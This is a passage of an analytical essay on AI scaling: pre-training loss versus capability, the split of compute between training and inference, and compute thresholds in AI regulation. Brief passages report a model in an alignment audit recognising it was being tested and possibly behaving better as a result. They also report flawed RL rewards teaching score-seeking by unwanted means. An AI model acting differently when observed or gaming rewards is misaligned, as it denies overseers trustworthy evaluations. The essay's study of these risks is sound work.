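| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
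| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The date for Fable 5.2 comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, but 机器之心 places it in September. Anthropic's losses are far below OpenAI's only because the two companies use different text, so losses should be compared only within each company.

Anthropic's released models show a steadier decline in loss than the sharp 2026 fall 机器之心 describes. Loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 (0.313 in March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by 0.025 a year from there to Claude Mythos Preview (0.250 in April 2026), and by 0.022 a year from there to Fable 5.2. The acceleration is mainly in the unreleased models, where loss fell by 0.013 in three months, equivalent to 0.052 a year, but three models over three months are too few to establish a trend.

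Release dates are also an uncertain guide to the timing of progress. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026. Delaying releases can make a developer's progress look slower than it is, then faster than it is when the developer catches up on them.

Commentators have inferred from the price of Mythos that it is a much larger model than its predecessors, but Anthropic hasn't confirmed this, and price is weak evidence because it also reflects demand and profit margin. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. That is less than half of Chow's figure for GPT-4.5. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress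 to better algorithms. Mythos could still be an exception, since he said "most" and not "all".

If McCandlish is right, much of the improvement in Anthropic's pre-training seems to have come from research and data, so the lower losses are not simply the result of much larger training runs. Even if better base models matter, it therefore doesn't follow that developers need to spend more on pre-training compute.

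### Loss and capability over the same period

Comparing the two measures shows how much capability can change while loss stays the same. Kaplan also scored OpenAI's models on AECI. He tested those models as released but tested Claude with the best settings available inside Anthropic, so comparing models within each company is safer than comparing across companies.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | AECI |
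|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, AECI rose by 22 points in 11 months (24 points a year) while loss barely changed. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, AECI rose by 27.4 points in 19 months (17 points a year) while loss fell by 0.141. OpenAI's models therefore improved faster when their loss was nearly flat than when it was falling.

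Anthropic's models suggest the opposite. From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, AECI rose at 16 points a year with no change in loss. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5, it rose at 22 points a year while loss fell. All these rates depend heavily on which models we choose as endpoints, but a given drop in loss clearly doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in capability.

Individual Claude models show this too. Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5, though its loss was only 0.002 lower. Fable 5.2 gained another 4.8 points, and its loss fell by 0.011. The unreleased model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 but scored 1.6 points less. Perhaps Anthropic hadn't finished post-training the August model, or had used an older method.

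The two accelerations also began at different times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration in its index to April 2024, when the best score began rising 90% faster. This was nearly two years before OpenAI's loss started to fall quickly, and it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and RL. According to 机器之心's report on the METR analysis, the index showed no comparable acceleration when the loss began falling faster in 2026.

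Unreleased models change this picture somewhat. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Mowshowitz, discusses a separate METR investigation of Anthropic, which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The case for acceleration is much weaker if we look only at public models, and the same is true for Anthropic's loss. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with research, which could have improved both pre-training and post-training.

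Pachocki accepts that loss doesn't capture reasoning, but he argues that it predicts when new abilities become possible. GPT-4 could make good use of written reasoning, which is why OpenAI went on to train models for it. He writes that once OpenAI had a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began producing groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics. Mowshowitz accepts this history but not the conclusion that loss predicts new abilities, because everything about these models improves over time. RL on mathematics and the compute available for each problem also increased in those years, so the breakthroughs would correlate with many things besides loss.

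Pachocki also expects smaller reductions in loss to matter more as models approach the limit of what anyone could predict. This is reasonable, since models learn to predict the easy tokens first, and correcting the remaining errors may require real understanding. It also makes his thesis harder to test, because a large jump in ability would support it whether loss fell a little or a lot.

### What can be credited to pre-training?

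Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives the clearest estimate of what better pre-training adds. GPT-4.5 scored 10 AECI points more, and OpenAI trained neither model to reason at length, though some of the gain may come from newer post-training. With the same base-model loss as GPT-4o, o1 scored 15.5 points more, so reasoning training with longer answers added more than GPT-4.5's better pre-training. This is consistent with Epoch's view that reasoning could substitute for roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although GPT-4o's training compute isn't public.

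These scores almost give us the comparison we need to tell complements from substitutes:

| Base model | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of about 0.904 | GPT-4o: 127 | o1: 142.5 |
| Loss of about 0.876 | GPT-4.5: 137 | No released model from the same period |

If reasoning training had added the same 15.5 points to GPT-4.5, its score would have been 152.5. A higher score would suggest that pre-training and reasoning training are complements, and a lower one that they are substitutes. GPT-5.5 had a similar loss to GPT-4.5, but we can't use its score instead because it came much later and had newer post-training. OpenAI also hasn't confirmed reports about the size and origin of GPT-5.5's base model, so we can't tell from them whether it descends from GPT-4.5 or is an unrelated model that predicts code equally well.

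Better pre-training, as measured by loss, probably didn't cause most of OpenAI's gains between GPT-4o and o3. But those gains may still have depended on pre-training. OpenAI started training models to reason only after it had a base model as good as GPT-4, and the same RL might have achieved very little on GPT-3. For 2026, it is difficult even to tell how much of the gains came from better pre-training, because loss fell while developers were also scaling up RL.

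Kaplan provides one comparison that keeps post-training more constant. Anthropic post-trained four models with successively larger and stronger base models at about the same time, then audited them for misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users. The scores, where lower is better, were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan argues that stronger base models generalise better from alignment training, much as the early experiments with human feedback suggested. But the audit gives only the scores after training, so we can't tell how much each model improved. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better in the audit than it would elsewhere.

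## How should compute be divided between training and deployment?

Developers have to set their budgets without knowing how much of their recent progress came from pre-training. Longer answers improve results a lot, which may be a reason to move compute from pre-training to serving users. Heavy use can still justify more training, because a developer trains a model once but runs inference every time someone uses it.

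### One training run, many answers

As we saw, inference has used as much compute as training once a model has generated three times as many tokens as it read in training. (Tokens it reads from users also count, at about the same rate.)

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses OpenAI as an example. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, at a time when developers trained models on roughly 10 trillion tokens. At that rate, inference would use as much compute as one such training run after about 300 days. The comparison is rough because OpenAI was serving several models at once. According to Villalobos and Atkinson, inference often takes far more compute than training over a model's life.

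More training can reduce the compute needed for deployment. A model with ten times as many parameters uses ten times as much compute per token, so it uses less compute per answer if it needs fewer than a tenth as many tokens. Suppose a 20-billion-parameter model writes 20,000 tokens to solve a typical problem, and a 200-billion-parameter model writes 1,500. The small model uses 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, and the large one uses 6 × 10¹⁴.

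If both models are trained on 10 trillion tokens, the large model takes an extra 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The compute it saves on each answer offsets this after 54 billion answers, which takes 54 days at a billion answers a day but about 148 years at a million a day. If the large model needed 5,000 tokens per answer instead, it would never make up the extra training compute, and the developer would have to justify that compute by better answers.

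Developers can also use the extra training compute to train a model of the same size on more text. The compute per token then stays the same, so any shortening of the model's answers saves compute. Overtraining a smaller model also lowers the compute per token. Heavy use is therefore a reason to put more compute into training, but not necessarily to build a larger model.

### The cheapest mix

How much more should a developer spend? Suppose it can cut training compute by one order of magnitude and keep the same capability by using b orders of magnitude more inference compute. If T is training compute, i is inference compute per answer and K is a constant set by the desired capability, then:

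T^b × i = K

For n answers, the total is:

total compute = T + n × i = T + n × K / T^b

The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to T is zero:

1 − b × n × K / T^(b+1) = 0

Since n × K / T^b is the total inference compute, this means T = b × (inference compute), so training's share of total compute is b / (1 + b).

We can get the same result from a small change. Raising training compute, T, by 1% uses an extra 1% of T and cuts inference compute by about b%. This lowers total compute as long as T is less than b times inference compute.

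The number of answers, n, affects both bills but not the share. The table shows what happens when use grows a hundredfold and the developer adjusts its training to match:

| b | Training share | Best training compute | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 40% | 16 times as much | about one sixth |
| 1 | 50% | 10 times as much | one tenth |
| 2 | 67% | 4.6 times as much | about one twenty-second |

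When b is 1, for example, a tenfold increase in training compute cuts the compute needed per answer to a tenth. Generating a hundred times as many answers then takes ten times as much inference compute, so training and inference grow by the same factor. Rough estimates put b between about 0.66 and 2, so training should get between 40% and 67% of the compute.

Epoch AI derives the same rule and concludes that training and inference should use similar amounts of compute. In its example, a laboratory uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. If b is 1, the laboratory could increase training tenfold, cut inference tenfold and serve users equally well with 20 units instead of 101. For the best split to be more lopsided than ten to one, b would have to be below 0.1 or above 10. Only the trade-off's value near the developer's current choice matters, so the trade-off doesn't have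 to hold over many orders of magnitude.

Small departures from the best split waste little compute. If b is 2, a developer that divides 300 units of compute equally between training and deployment could get the same result with about 283, so it wastes 6%. If b is 1, giving training 20% of the compute instead of 50% requires 25% more in total, and giving it 10% requires 67% more. We should therefore expect laboratories to avoid extreme splits, but not to cluster tightly around 50%.

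### Where the formula breaks down

The formula assumes that b stays constant, but the trade-off has limits in both directions. Where longer reasoning has stopped helping, no amount of inference can replace lost training, so b is effectively infinite and the developer should train more. In the other direction, answers can't keep getting shorter. With b at 1, a millionfold increase in use would call for a thousand times as much training and a thousandth of the compute per answer. If a typical answer took 10,000 tokens, a model of the same size would have to answer in 10, which is too short for most purposes. Once further training stops shortening answers or reducing the compute per token, inference takes a growing share of compute. Epoch AI considers this the most plausible way for its conclusion to fail.

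A single model also serves many kinds of request. Extra inference may replace training well for programming but poorly for factual questions. If the trade-off holds for each kind, the relevant b is the average of their b values, weighted by the inference compute each kind uses. A model that people use mostly for programming could need a different split from one they use mostly to look up facts.

Uncertain demand is a more practical problem, because the developer must choose T before it knows n. Suppose b is 1 and the developer plans to use 100 units of compute for training and 100 for inference. If demand is ten times higher than expected, training makes up 9% of the total, and if demand is ten times lower, it makes up 91%. Either way, the developer uses 74% more compute than if it had predicted demand correctly. Epoch AI lists distillation among the techniques that raise training compute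 to lower inference compute, and a developer that underestimated demand could use it after release to correct part of the error.

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that developers must book much of their computing capacity years before they know how much their customers will use. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Anthropic's products is nearing saturation, which could leave the company struggling to pay for the hundreds of billions of dollars of compute it has committed to.

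Hardware also affects the split, because generating text uses GPUs less efficiently than training does. If a FLOP of inference costs three times as much as a FLOP of training, the cheapest mix still gives training b / (1 + b) of the spending, but a larger share of the FLOP (75% when b is 1). The relative price changes quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through longer tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of compute therefore supported about 1.8 times as much of this work.

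A chip shortage is harder to handle, because the developer can't buy the cheapest mix of training and deployment compute at a constant price. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that about $5 billion of the company's $9.9 billion compute bill that quarter came from short-term commitments, at much higher prices than its long-term contracts. In a shortage, the cost of a training run includes the revenue the developer could have earned by using the same chips to serve customers.

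Replacing a model sooner leaves fewer answers over which to spread its training compute. If a developer replaces a model after six months instead of two years, and use is steady, the model gives a quarter as many answers. With b at 1, the optimal training compute falls by half. Training's share of total compute stays the same if the developer planned for the early replacement, but is too high if a competitor forced it unexpectedly. Reusing a base model for several releases spreads its training compute over more answers.

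### What laboratories spend

Recent estimates are broadly consistent with comparable spending on training and deployment, though laboratories don't all publish the same figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference for users. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives firmer totals but not the full split, part of which is estimated in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

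| Developer and period | R&D, including training | Serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | More than half | Less than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least 51% | At most 49% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66% | At most 34% |

Anthropic's serving share here includes free access, and its R&D share includes its staff's use of Claude. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute, at most 27% of it on serving paying customers. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that the company spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, which puts training at 60% of the total.

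The two companies moved in opposite directions, so there is no common trend towards deployment. Anthropic runs all its workloads on one pool of compute, so it could have moved more of it to customers. It kept about two thirds for purposes other than serving customers even though demand exceeded supply, which suggests that it expected a high return on R&D.

The split in a single year's budget can also differ from the split over a model's lifetime. Suppose a developer spends as much on running each model as it spent on training it a year earlier, and all its spending triples each year. In any given year, it spends three times as much on training the next model as on running the current one, so training gets 75% of that year's budget, although it accounts for 50% of each model's lifetime spending.

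If spending grows by a factor g between training and use, training's share of the current budget is b × g / (1 + b × g). Anthropic's cost of serving users, including free access, grew about 2.7 times in a year. If that growth continues and b is 1, the formula gives an R&D share of 62% for a six-month delay between training and use, and 73% for a one-year delay. The actual share of at least 66% is compatible with these estimates.

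OpenAI's even split is harder to explain in this way. Its computing capacity, measured by electrical power, has tripled each year. With a one-year delay, an even split would be optimal only if b were about a third, which is below the estimates we have. Many other things could explain the difference, including limits on how fast OpenAI can expand research, so we can't infer b from its budget.

Counting all R&D as training is also questionable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs for released models made up only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The figures for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

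OpenAI spent roughly ten times as much on inference as on final training runs in 2025, if those runs still took about 10% of its R&D spending. Whether this contradicts the formula depends on how experimental compute changes with the size of the final run. If a run ten times larger needs ten times as much experimental compute, the developer should count both the run and the experiments as training compute (T). If the experiments need the same compute whatever the size of the run, they don't affect the choice, and only the final run belongs in T. Experimental compute probably grows with the size of the run, but less than proportionally, since some experiments prepare for one large run while others produce ideas that later models also use.

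Followers might need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked for the leaders. Denain and Wu find some support for this in MiniMax's higher share, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a video model whose training compute Denain and Wu could only estimate roughly.

### Dividing training between pre-training and RL

A similar calculation can divide the training budget between pre-training and RL. Suppose a tenfold increase in compute adds p points to the final score when spent on pre-training and r points when spent on RL. The best RL share is then r / (p + r). If pre-training adds 15 points and RL adds 5, RL should get 25% of the budget. If pre-training adds only 10 points, RL's share rises to 33%.

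Shen and colleagues measured the best split of compute between pre-training and RL in their chess experiments. For each model size and total budget, they started RL from versions with different amounts of pre-training, spent the remaining compute on RL, and recorded which combination scored highest. With small budgets, starting RL early didn't make up for the weaker base model. The best RL share rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for the 20-million-parameter model.

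In the simple formula, this would mean that a tenfold increase in pre-training went from adding 19 times as many points as a tenfold increase in RL to adding about twice as many. These ratios are only illustrative, because the researchers could choose only among the model versions they had saved. The model's size was also fixed, so extra pre-training could only mean training on more text, which helps a very small model less and less. A developer that can also enlarge the model can use extra pre-training compute more effectively, which might keep the RL share lower.

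The best split also depends on how success is measured. The 5% to 32% range is for success on the first attempt. For success in at least one of 16 attempts, more pre-training was often the better use of compute. A developer that plans to sample many answers and check them would therefore have less reason to spend heavily on RL.

### Why repeated sampling favours smaller models

Repeated sampling also changes the best size of the base model. Roberts and colleagues set one budget for training and another for answering each question, then looked for the best combination of parameters (N), training tokens (D) and samples (k):

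training: 6 × N × D ≤ training budget

inference: 2 × N × k ≤ inference budget

The second formula counts compute per generated token. In the main forecast, the inference budget is 140 billion FLOP per token, enough for one sample from a 70-billion-parameter model. The same budget allows 70 samples from a 1-billion-parameter model or 700 from a 100-million-parameter model.

One of their two models of performance extends the usual formula for pre-training loss:

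loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

E is the loss that remains however large the other quantities become, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Without repeated sampling, the best N balances the second and third terms, because a larger model leaves less compute for training text. With a fixed inference budget, a larger N also means fewer samples, which raises the last term. The best model is therefore smaller and trained on more text than it would be without repeated sampling.

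Their other approach predicts pass@k directly and allows questions to differ in difficulty. Using only the average success rate would make repeated sampling look too effective. Suppose a model solves half the questions 20% of the time and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 10%. If that rate applied to every question, ten attempts would succeed 65% of the time. The true figure is 45%, because more attempts don't help with the questions the model never solves.

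Roberts and colleagues fitted both approaches to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters, and both favoured training on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. To check this prediction, they pre-trained heavily overtrained models, which did better than models with the usual compute-optimal split at the same inference budget. The advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning, even though overtrained models were harder to fine-tune.

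The evidence for much larger models is weak because the tasks were simple enough for small base models and the forecasts extend to 10²⁵ FLOP, far beyond the training runs tested. The study also set separate budgets for training and deployment, so its results show which model to train once those budgets are fixed, but not how to divide compute between them.

In the chess experiments, by contrast, the model size that gave the lowest pre-training loss for a given compute budget was also close to the best for solving puzzles, even with 16 attempts. The two results differ because Shen and colleagues gave every model 16 attempts regardless of size, while Roberts and colleagues gave smaller models more attempts, in proportion to the compute they saved on each one.

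Suppose a large model solves a problem 30% of the time and a model one tenth its size solves it 10% of the time. The large model is better if both get the same number of attempts. But the small model can make ten attempts with the inference compute the large model uses for one, and it then succeeds 65% of the time, provided someone can recognise the correct answer. If the small model solved the problem only 3% of the time, ten attempts would succeed 26% of the time and the large model would still be better.

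The chess study does count the compute used for attempts during RL, when larger models also need more compute per attempt, but it doesn't count compute used after training. Its results are therefore more relevant to a developer who wants the best first answer from a fixed training budget, while the results of Roberts and colleagues are more relevant to one who expects to sample the finished model many times.

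### Dividing the RL budget

RL training also divides compute between generating attempts, learning from them and judging them. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) compared different splits at roughly equal total compute. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

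For the 3-billion-parameter model, the best observed split depended on the type of reward. When simple rules were used to score the answers, training reward was highest with about 72% of the compute used for learning. With a process reward model, a second model that scores reasoning steps, the best share for learning was about 44%.

Part of the difference comes from the compute used for judging. By the usual formulas, a 3-billion-parameter model uses 6 billion FLOP to generate a token and 18 billion to learn from it, so learning takes 75% of the compute. If a 7-billion-parameter model also scores that token, it uses another 14 billion, and learning's share falls to 47%. These figures are rough because LoRA somewhat reduces the compute needed for learning, but they are close to the results. However, the best share was also about 45% with an imitation of the process reward that takes less compute,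 which the compute used by a large judge can't explain.

The best split for training reward wasn't always the best for other measures. On two maths benchmarks, a setting with a lot of learning usually did best whichever reward the researchers used. A separate model that judged the quality of the reasoning gave its highest scores to a middle setting. The best benchmark averages for the five types of reward ranged only from 69.8% to 71.4%, on 500 questions in total, so the differences between them could be due to chance.

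The experiments also used only two attempts per problem, so they are a limited test of how much a model gains from more attempts. Wilhelm and Kao don't claim to know the best share for other models or tasks. They recommend that researchers report the total RL compute and how much goes to each activity.

### A smaller share can go with a higher value

The best share for pre-training depends on what else a developer can buy, so it can fall even when pre-training becomes more valuable. Suppose each tenfold increase in pre-training adds 10 points to a model's score and RL adds nothing. All the training compute should go to pre-training. Researchers then find an RL method that adds 10 points for each tenfold increase in RL compute. The table shows the new best share for pre-training, depending on how the method changes what pre-training adds:

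| Relationship between pre-training and RL | Points from ten times the pre-training | Best pre-training share |
|---|---|---|
| Complements | 15 | 60% |
| Neither | 10 | 50% |
| Substitutes | 5 | 33% |

Pre-training's share falls from 100% in every row, including the one where extra pre-training has become more useful. The amount of pre-training can still rise. In the first row, a developer that doubles its training budget should do 20% more pre-training than before.

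Growth in deployment has a similar effect. Suppose b is 1 and a developer uses 100 units of compute for training and 100 for inference. Doubling the training compute would take another 100 units and save 50 on inference, so it isn't worth it. If use then grows ninefold, training's share falls to 10% of the total, but doubling the training compute would now save 450 units on inference for the same extra 100.

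A smaller pre-training budget doesn't necessarily mean that pre-training has lost its value. If GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, as Epoch AI estimates, OpenAI probably saw better immediate uses for the money than a larger run. We can't tell from that choice whether RL had made pre-training more or less valuable.

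## Does pre-training compute still measure what a model can do?

How developers divide their compute also matters to regulators, because several laws use a model's training compute to decide whether it needs extra oversight. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, points out that these laws are largely based on the assumption that scaling up pre-training is the path to more capable AI. That assumption looks weaker now that o3 can far outscore GPT-4o with a base model that predicts text no better than GPT-4o's. OpenAI has proposed pre-training loss as an alternative measure, but it also fails to capture some differences in capability.

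### Why laws count training compute

Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is the best available first filter for finding models that might cause large-scale harm. It correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. Because they consider it an imperfect proxy for risk, they would use a threshold only to decide which models developers must report and evaluate, and would choose safeguards based on the evaluation results. They also want regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures as the technology changes.

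The thresholds differ by a factor of ten. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives 10²⁵ FLOP for the EU's AI Act, which places extra requirements on models above that line, and 10²⁶ for California's SB 53, which combines it with a revenue threshold to decide which companies it covers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶, according to 机器之心.

These laws count more than pre-training compute. The EU Act includes compute for activities meant to improve a model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's definition includes fine-tuning and RL. This additional compute can determine whether a law applies. DeepSeek-V4's pre-training used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only 3% short of the EU threshold, so the compute for its expert models and their distillation could easily bring the total above it.

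Even when all training compute is counted, two models with the same total can differ a lot in ability, depending on how their developers split it among training techniques. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that these techniques differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, with reasoning training as the main example.

Better algorithms cause a similar problem. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models reportedly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, though they could still be above the EU threshold. A single run above 10²⁶ is enough to bring a company under California's law, but 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without one, even if it did nothing to slow its research. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

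### More inference after release

Ord describes two ways inference could weaken compute thresholds. In one, a developer trains a model below the threshold and then gives it far more compute to answer each question. His example is a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times more inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP.

The example follows from a rule of thumb in an earlier version of the work, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025):

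effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten thousand times more inference is four orders of magnitude. Multiplying that by 0.7 gives 2.8 orders of magnitude, which takes the model from 10²⁴ to almost 10²⁷.

Ord expects this to matter first for a few important tasks, where someone might use 100,000 times the normal amount of inference compute. A 10,000-token answer from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so 100,000 times as much is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 0.006% of the compute in the model's main pre-training run. A user could afford that for one dangerous question without coming near a training-compute threshold.

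The February version describes this as "breaking the strategy" of compute thresholds. In October, Ord writes that inference "complicates" the thresholds, but that regulators shouldn't necessarily abandon them. Models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference, so he expects they will probably remain the most capable.

In that form, the argument works for a threshold meant to find the strongest models, but not for one meant to mark a fixed level of danger. If extra inference makes every model more capable, the models above the threshold stay ahead, but some below it gain the capabilities that worried lawmakers. A regulator concerned with a particular danger would have to keep lowering the threshold.

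Ruiloba Portilla thinks this route is limited. His estimate, before the corrections discussed earlier, is that 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute can replace one of training compute. That is almost the same as Ord's figure, since 1 / 1.4 is about 0.7, but they disagree about how far the exchange can go. Because scores in his data level off, he doubts that more inference could make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match one trained with 10²⁷.

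He is probably right about ordinary test questions, where extra inference seems to substitute for roughly a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. The evidence from long tasks is less reassuring. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, three recent models were still making progress at 100 million tokens. Cyberattacks are among the dangers regulators care about most.

Regulators could test models with large inference budgets, and Ord notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to take inference into account. He also considers a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them to use a lot of inference, though this would make the rules less clear. Adding deployment compute to the total would be harder still because, according to the February version, the current rules identify dangerous models, and this total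 would depend on how each person uses the model.

### Inference that becomes training data

In Ord's other route, a developer uses inference during training. The developer has a model reason at length to produce better answers than usual, then trains a new model of similar size to give those answers directly. The developer then repeats the process with the new model.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. At each stage, a network guided a search through possible moves, and further training taught it to predict the search's choices. Within 72 hours, it was winning 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days, the network alone had reached professional strength, with an Elo rating of 3,055, but search raised its rating to 5,185.

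Ord doesn't know whether the method will work for language models, and it may well stall quickly outside mathematics and programming, where programs can check the answers. If it works, the inference would count as training compute under the EU Act, and the total would pass the threshold. But the Act's oversight starts only when a company puts the model on the EU market, so a company could make its internal models much stronger without outsiders knowing.

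Ruiloba Portilla finds this route harder to dismiss, though he can't observe it directly. He estimates that developers shrink their models by about half every 15 months relative to the compute-optimal size, which makes generating data cheaper. The cost of running one set of benchmarks also fell by a median factor of 73 a year.

Neither trend is much evidence about whether the loop is happening. Developers also want small models because they are cheaper to serve to users. The cost estimate is unstable, since another way of averaging gives a factor of 32,000, or 27 if one outlying group is excluded. It is also an estimate of falling prices, which are partly due to better hardware, while the thresholds are set in FLOP.

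Whether this route evades a threshold also depends on how much of the earlier compute is counted. Suppose a developer trains model A with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, uses 3 × 10²⁴ to generate data with it, and trains model B on that data with another 8 × 10²⁴. Model B's own training is below the EU threshold. Including the data generation brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold, and including model A's training as well brings it to 1.9 × 10²⁵.

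### Separate limits for pre-training and post-training

Ruiloba Portilla was examining a stricter proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence until it is safe. It has three limits:

| Training run | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Above 10²² FLOP | Needs declaration, approval and oversight |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
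| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

Olmo 3's main pre-training run, at 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would slightly exceed the pre-training limit. The separate limit on post-training matters because strong base models already exist, and a ban on new pre-training runs would not stop a developer from applying more RL to one of them.

The post-training limit would rule out the largest RL runs. Ord estimates that xAI used about 10²⁶ FLOP to post-train Grok 4, a thousand times the limit. But the limit would still allow a lot of RL. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token, a 32-billion-parameter model could learn from about 39 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

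A compute limit on post-training would restrain RL much more than distillation, in which a weaker model learns to copy a stronger one. If the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 averaged 10,000 tokens, one pass through them took a 32-billion-parameter student about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than 2% of the limit. Yet that student ended up stronger than the version trained with RL.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

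In his post for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki proposes that developers agree on shared limits based on pre-training loss and other measurements. Developers would not cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

Loss has an advantage over compute because it also reflects improvements in algorithms and data. Pachocki also argues that loss remains informative when benchmarks no longer are. The tests that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by GPT-4, but OpenAI has tracked loss throughout. He thinks new abilities emerge as loss falls. If so, a limit based on loss could apply before anyone knows which abilities to test for. Developers can also measure loss before RL begins.

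He expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. If loss fell by 0.156 a year, the rate Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found for 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four. That would leave very little time to agree on a limit above that range.

Pachocki admits that loss doesn't correspond to any task people care about, that nobody knows its lowest possible value, and that developers use different data. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests partly solving the last problem by reporting bits per byte. Bits per byte is the total loss divided by the length of the text in bytes, so it doesn't depend on how each company splits text into tokens. Companies would still need to agree on which text to use.

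### Kaplan's three drawbacks

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but gives three reasons not to use it as a limit. The most important is that loss doesn't reflect gains from RL. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on Anthropic's capability index, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Pachocki concedes the general point.

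Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make loss look worse at almost no cost. 机器之心 lists several of his examples, including changing how the size of the updates shrinks at the end of pre-training and switching to text diffusion, which doesn't train the model to predict the next token. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a worse figure wouldn't hurt sales. But to make a model look worse on a broad set of capability tests, a developer would have to make the product worse or use deliberate deception, which auditors have a better chance of catching.

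Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, make the same objection with the simpler example of a model built without the letter Z, which could still be extremely capable. Suppose 1% of the tokens in a test contain that letter and the model gives each a probability of one in a million. Those tokens add about 0.14 to its loss, as much as the loss of OpenAI's models fell between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They still think a limit on loss would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development.

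The third drawback is that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards smaller base models with very intensive RL. They might also move next-token prediction into the RL stage, which would still be pre-training. Kaplan thinks heavy RL is riskier because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by unwanted means. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

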